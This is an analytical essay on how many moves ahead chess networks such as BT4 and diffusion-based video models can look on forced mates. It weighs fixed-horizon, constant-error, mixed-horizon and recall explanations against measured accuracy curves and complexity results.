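### Horizons and constant errors on forced mates

A fixed horizon and a constant chance of error both give numerical predictions. The first row of the table gives the whole-line accuracies that Miłosz and colleagues measured for BT4, and the other rows are calculations.

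| | Mate in one | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |
| Horizon of three moves, then guessing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 24% | 6% |
| Same chance of error at every move | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.2% | 97.7% | 97.1% |
| Same chance of error at every ply read | 99.7% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 95.4% | 92.8% |

The horizon row describes a network that has to guess when a line is longer than three moves. Its guesses are assumed to be right about 24% of the time, which is the accuracy of the crude rule of playing a mate, a capture or a check in the puzzles with the greatest required search depth. To solve a mate in five, such a network would have to guess the first two moves correctly, leaving a mate in three that it could solve without guessing. BT4's accuracy does not drop in this way.

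The last row is a harsher version of constant error. To choose the first move of a mate in *N* by reading the line to its end, a network has to read 2*N* − 1 plies. For its second move it reads 2*N* − 3, and so on down to a single ply for the mating move. If it reads each ply correctly with probability *q*, and any misreading spoils the move, it solves the whole line with probability

$$q^{(2N-1)+(2N-3)+\dots+1}=q^{N^2}$$

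This formula falls much faster than ordinary compounding. But if we set *q* to match BT4's result on mates in two, it still predicts 92.8% for mates in five, far above the measured 58.0%. So even in this form, a constant error rate doesn't fit the results on mates, and the individual plies must get harder to read as the mate gets longer.

Constant error fits the results for the diffusion models of Razlighi and colleagues better. On puzzles of all kinds, a second solver move multiplies the video model's whole-line accuracy by 0.54 and a third by 0.52, close to the geometric decline that constant error would produce. Evidently, the same explanation can fit one network and set of puzzles but not another.

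The case against a fixed horizon is weaker because nobody has measured how well BT4 guesses on long mates. Accuracy would drop sharply beyond a horizon only if the network guessed badly there, and natural-looking first moves could make BT4's guesses much better than the crude rule's. But the estimated first-move rates for mates in four and five were 83% and 75%, so with a horizon of three moves BT4 would have to guess right about four times in five, which seems too often to be guessing. The estimated rate also fell from 98.9% for mates in two to 93.7% for mates in three, where a three-move horizon should cause no loss.

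### A horizon that moves with training

The maze experiment of Razlighi and colleagues shows a real limit on lookahead. The model trained to draw only its first step was almost always right when the deciding wall was one or two cells away, but did no better than chance when it was five or more cells away.

The network's design didn't fix even this horizon. When Razlighi and colleagues trained the same kind of model for twice as long on the same maps, its accuracy with the wall three to eight cells away rose from 54.2% to 84.7%, and at twelve cells it was 70.9%. Accuracy now declined gradually with distance instead of dropping sharply. The model that learned to draw the next eight moves also failed gradually once the wall lay beyond them, with 96% accuracy at ten cells, 87% at fourteen and 71% at sixteen. The later curves alone give little reason to suspect that a sharp horizon ever existed.

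The drawn moves had to follow the route to help with distant walls. A third model learned to draw three moves along the route, which helped it with walls up to three cells away. A fourth learned to draw seven moves that left the route. Drawing them took as many frames as the model needed, but it did not help with walls five or more cells away.

In chess, too, training the video model to draw the continuation improves its first move, but the improvement doesn't seem to come mainly from looking further ahead. Razlighi and colleagues compared this model with one trained to draw only the first move and the resulting board. The model trained on continuations had higher first-move accuracy, by 14.7 points on puzzles with one solver move, 8.3 points with two, 6.5 with three and 6.3 with four or more. If the extra training had mainly helped the model look further ahead, the long puzzles should have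 gained the most.

### A smooth curve can hide many cliffs

A network's horizon may also vary with the position. Suppose a third of the puzzles at each length have cluttered positions, a third ordinary ones and a third simple ones. The network solves every mate in up to two moves in cluttered positions, three in ordinary ones and four in simple ones, but no longer mates. It then solves all mates in two, 67% of mates in three, 33% of mates in four and no mates in five. The combined curve falls in equal steps, although accuracy in each kind of position drops from 100% to zero at a single length.

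With more kinds of position, the steps can take any size. If *H* is the horizon in a randomly chosen position and we ignore lucky guesses, accuracy at length *N* is

$$A(N)=P(H\ge N)$$

Any curve that only goes down can be written this way. For BT4, the horizon would be one move or less in 1.2% of positions, two moves in 6.2%, three in 15.4%, four in 19.2%, and five or more in 58.0%. These shares match the measured results exactly because they are just the drops between neighbouring columns of the table.

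BT4's smooth curve rules out a single horizon shared by all positions, but it doesn't rule out horizons altogether. A mixture of horizons fits the curve exactly, but that isn't evidence for the mixture, because such a mixture would fit any other falling curve equally well.

Independent evidence gives some reason to expect the reach to vary. Cruz found that the older Leela network relies on partly different attention heads in different puzzles. Head L12H12 matters most when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, is more active in longer lines without a mate. Cruz's estimate of a limit near the seventh ply may therefore combine different limits for different kinds of position.

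To detect a mixture, researchers would have to group the positions by a feature chosen in advance, such as the number of legal replies, and check each group for a sharp drop in accuracy.

### Two measures of length, two shapes

The video model's results also depend on how we measure length. When Razlighi and colleagues group puzzles by mate length, the model's first-move accuracy falls steadily from 92.4% to 64.4%. When they group by required search depth, accuracy drops after depth 1 and then stays between 41% and 48%.

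That second curve is a poor fit for a very short horizon followed by guessing, although it has roughly the right shape. A horizon should give almost perfect accuracy before the drop, but the model is right only 69.2% of the time at depth 1. It would also have to guess about twice as well as the crude rule at every greater depth. A constant chance of error per ply fits no better if required depth really counts the plies the model must read, because accuracy should then keep falling as depth increases.

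Required depth isn't a direct count of plies, however, so this is only weak evidence against constant error. Recall fits the flat part of the curve better, since a network can recognize a familiar sacrifice however deep an engine has to search to justify it.

### How much could recall explain?

Copying moves from similar training positions explains little of the diffusion models' success. For 763 test puzzles, the training data contained a position that differed in at most four squares. Playing the move recorded for that position was right 52.9% of the time, compared with 61.9% for the image model with its full 20 steps. The gap was much wider on the puzzles least like any training position. Increasing the training data from one million to three million puzzles raised the accuracy of copying from 15.3% to 18.6% and the model's accuracy from 39.9% to 56.0%.

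However, these comparisons test memory for whole boards. A network could more plausibly recall smaller patterns that span several moves, such as the h-file pattern behind the knight sacrifice on g6. A network that stores many of these patterns can play a long combination correctly without working through it.

Unless someone counts how often each pattern occurs, rarity can explain almost any decline in accuracy with length. Lichess lists almost as many mates in two as mates in one, but the video model misses 12.8% of mates in two and only 7.6% of mates in one. Rarity could still explain this gap, because there are many more ways to arrange a mate in two, so each particular arrangement is rarer.

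The endgame tests give recall some direct support, since the raw network's mistakes there correlated more with the number of positions at each depth than with the depth itself. The maze results are evidence against recall as a complete explanation, because the question was the same on every map and distance alone determined whether the model could answer it.

### Is the right move close behind on long mates?

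BT4's errors fit the last explanation well in one respect. BT4 ranks the right move second in 71% of them, and it even misses a few mates in one. But these errors come from puzzles of all kinds, and nobody has published how the right move's rank varies with mate length.

The solution probabilities allow a rough check. Across all of BT4's errors, the right move has a geometric mean probability of about 19%, calculated from the averages that Miłosz and colleagues report for errors that later training corrected and for those it didn't. On mates in five, the estimated geometric mean for the first move is 47%, counting both solved and missed puzzles. If BT4 typically gives the first move 63% when it finds it, the missed first moves would average about 19%, the same as for its errors overall, but if it typically gives 80%, they would average about 9%.

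When a network misses a long mate, the right move may rank as close behind its choice as it does in other positions, or it may rank much lower. A high rank wouldn't show that the network had looked ahead, because a move can come second just by looking natural. Tests on Leela's middle layers showed that some discarded solutions do depend on look-ahead, but those probably make up less than half of its misses.

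We also can't predict from outranking how accuracy should change with length. By ranking safe moves higher, the network could miss the same share of mates at every length, or a larger share of the long ones if these more often begin with a sacrifice.

### A fixed amount of work

A forward pass takes the same amount of computation whether mate is one move away or fifty, about 7.6 billion arithmetic operations for BT4. So in one sense the network has a limit on how many moves ahead it can look.

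Miłosz and colleagues note that there are 197,281 legal ways to play the first four plies of a game, or about 21 choices per ply. At that rate, a mate in five would involve roughly 800 billion lines of nine plies. That is more than 100 times the number of operations in BT4's forward pass, so BT4 can't be checking every line.

The arithmetic rules out checking every line, but not checking a selection of them. If only four moves were worth considering at each of the solver's five turns, and two at each of the opponent's four, there would be 4⁵ × 2⁴ = 16,384 lines.

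*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* finds that BT4 processes different candidate moves largely in parallel, with the important information gradually collecting on the squares where each move starts and ends. The study therefore gives no reason to think that considering more candidates requires more layers.

### Why the hardness of chess doesn't set a limit here

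Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who can force a win in chess on an *n* by *n* board is "EXPTIME-complete", and Robson proved the same for Go in 1983, according to *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* (2018). Any method that is right about every position must therefore take time that grows exponentially with the size of the board.

*A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) outlines the chess proof, which starts from an abstract game. Two players take turns changing the value of a true-or-false variable, and certain combinations of values make a player lose. Earlier work had shown that deciding who can force a win in this game is EXPTIME-complete. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein built chess positions that represent the game, with a small cluster of pieces for each variable, so that White has a forced win exactly when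 the first player of the abstract game does. A fast method for chess would therefore also solve the abstract game quickly, which is impossible.

The result does apply to a network with one fixed set of weights that runs on boards of any size. Its computation grows with the number of squares, or in a transformer with the number of pairs of squares, but not exponentially, so it must get some positions wrong on large enough boards.

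The theorem applies only as boards grow, whereas an ordinary chessboard always has 64 squares. A board of fixed size has a finite number of positions, so in principle a large enough table could hold the answer for every one, as tablebases already do for positions with up to seven pieces. The proof also uses positions unlike any on Lichess. *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey of such results, explains that each side has one king, while its numbers of queens, rooks, bishops and pawns grow with the board.

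The theorem also doesn't make mates in five hard, even on large boards. The difficulty comes from wins with no limit on their length. To find a win within five moves, a program can try every line of nine plies. The number of those lines grows as the ninth power of the number of legal moves, so the search is slow but doesn't take exponential time. *The mate-in-n problem of infinite chess is decidable* (2012) shows that an algorithm can answer the question for any fixed number of moves even on a board without edges, where a queen may have infinitely many moves.

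### How far could 15 layers look?

If we assume that each layer can follow only one more ply, BT4, with 15 layers, could look at most 15 plies ahead.

In November 2026, Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, showed that a transformer's reach can grow much faster than this. They studied directed graphs, which are sets of points joined by one-way connections. The network receives the list of connections, a current point and a target, and must choose where to step next. They proved that for every *k* of at least 3, a transformer with *k* layers can prefer steps from which the target is still within reach, looking ahead

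$$1+2^{k-3}$$

steps in total. The first layer records the connections, and the second collects the points that are one step away from each point. Every layer after that doubles the distance. If the network already knows which points lie within four steps of each other, it can join two such stretches to find everything within eight. The last layer checks whether the target is among the points found and picks the next step.

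A network with three layers looks two steps ahead, one with six layers looks nine steps ahead (the number of plies in a mate in five), and one with fifteen layers looks 4,097 steps ahead. BT4's number of layers alone is therefore no reason to expect it to have a short horizon.

This doesn't show that BT4 could see 4,097 plies ahead in chess. A graph has no opponent, so one path to the target is enough, whereas a forced mate has to work against every reply. The doubling step joins two stretches of a path at a single point. In chess, the position after four plies depends on the opponent's choices, so a plan has no single point at which to join its parts, and no comparable shortcut is known for games in general. A network could instead work backwards from checkmate at one ply per layer. Even at that rate, nine plies would fit within 15 layers, with six left for other work.

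The construction also requires each input token to carry at least one number for every point in the graph. BT4 stores 1,024 numbers for each square, so if every chess position were a point, it would run out of space after about a thousand positions. The graph network is also given a list of connections, whereas BT4 has to compute which moves are possible using its weights. If BT4's look-ahead is limited, its width and training are more likely causes than its number of layers.

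The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist. Ma and Sojoudi prove that training can find the important weights in the two-layer version, starting from a first layer they set by hand and using very regular examples. They have no such proof for the deeper versions, and they note that large trained models appear to search approximately, guided by heuristics.

### What a curve can establish

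A curve of accuracy against length can show how many moves ahead a network is reliable on one collection of puzzles, but the answer depends on the accuracy we require. On the Lichess mates, BT4 stays above 90% up to three moves, or five plies. If we require only 75%, the limit is four moves, and if we require only 50%, it is at least five.

The number of moves a network can reliably look ahead depends on the test as well as the network. On the composed problems from 2024, an older Leela network found the first move more often in deeper mates than in shorter ones, so a maximum number of moves can't describe its reliability there. In Go, KataGo can misjudge a large ring-shaped group one ply before losing it and still judge much longer fights correctly.

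A curve records only whether the network's moves were right, so it can't establish what method the network uses. A network that had stored thousands of patterns could produce the same curve as one that worked through each line.

The video model draws a continuation as well as a first move, and the continuation is often wrong even when the first move is right. The version trained on one million puzzles found the first move 41.7% of the time. When that move was right, the reply it drew matched the recorded one in 40.9% of puzzles. Some of the other replies were just as good, but only 51.4% of all the replies it drew were the best by Stockfish's evaluation, so the model drew an inferior defence in almost half of these puzzles.

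When the model's first move was wrong, the opponent's reply it drew was the best one in only 28.6% of puzzles. The drawn reply typically made the mistake look good, leaving the model's side with a chance of winning 35.9 percentage points higher on average than the best reply would have. These errors appear at the second ply, however long the solution is. The drawings also may not show what led to the first move. In maze tests, Razlighi and colleagues found that training the model to draw the continuation improves its first move, but the model doesn't gain from consulting the continuation while choosing that move.
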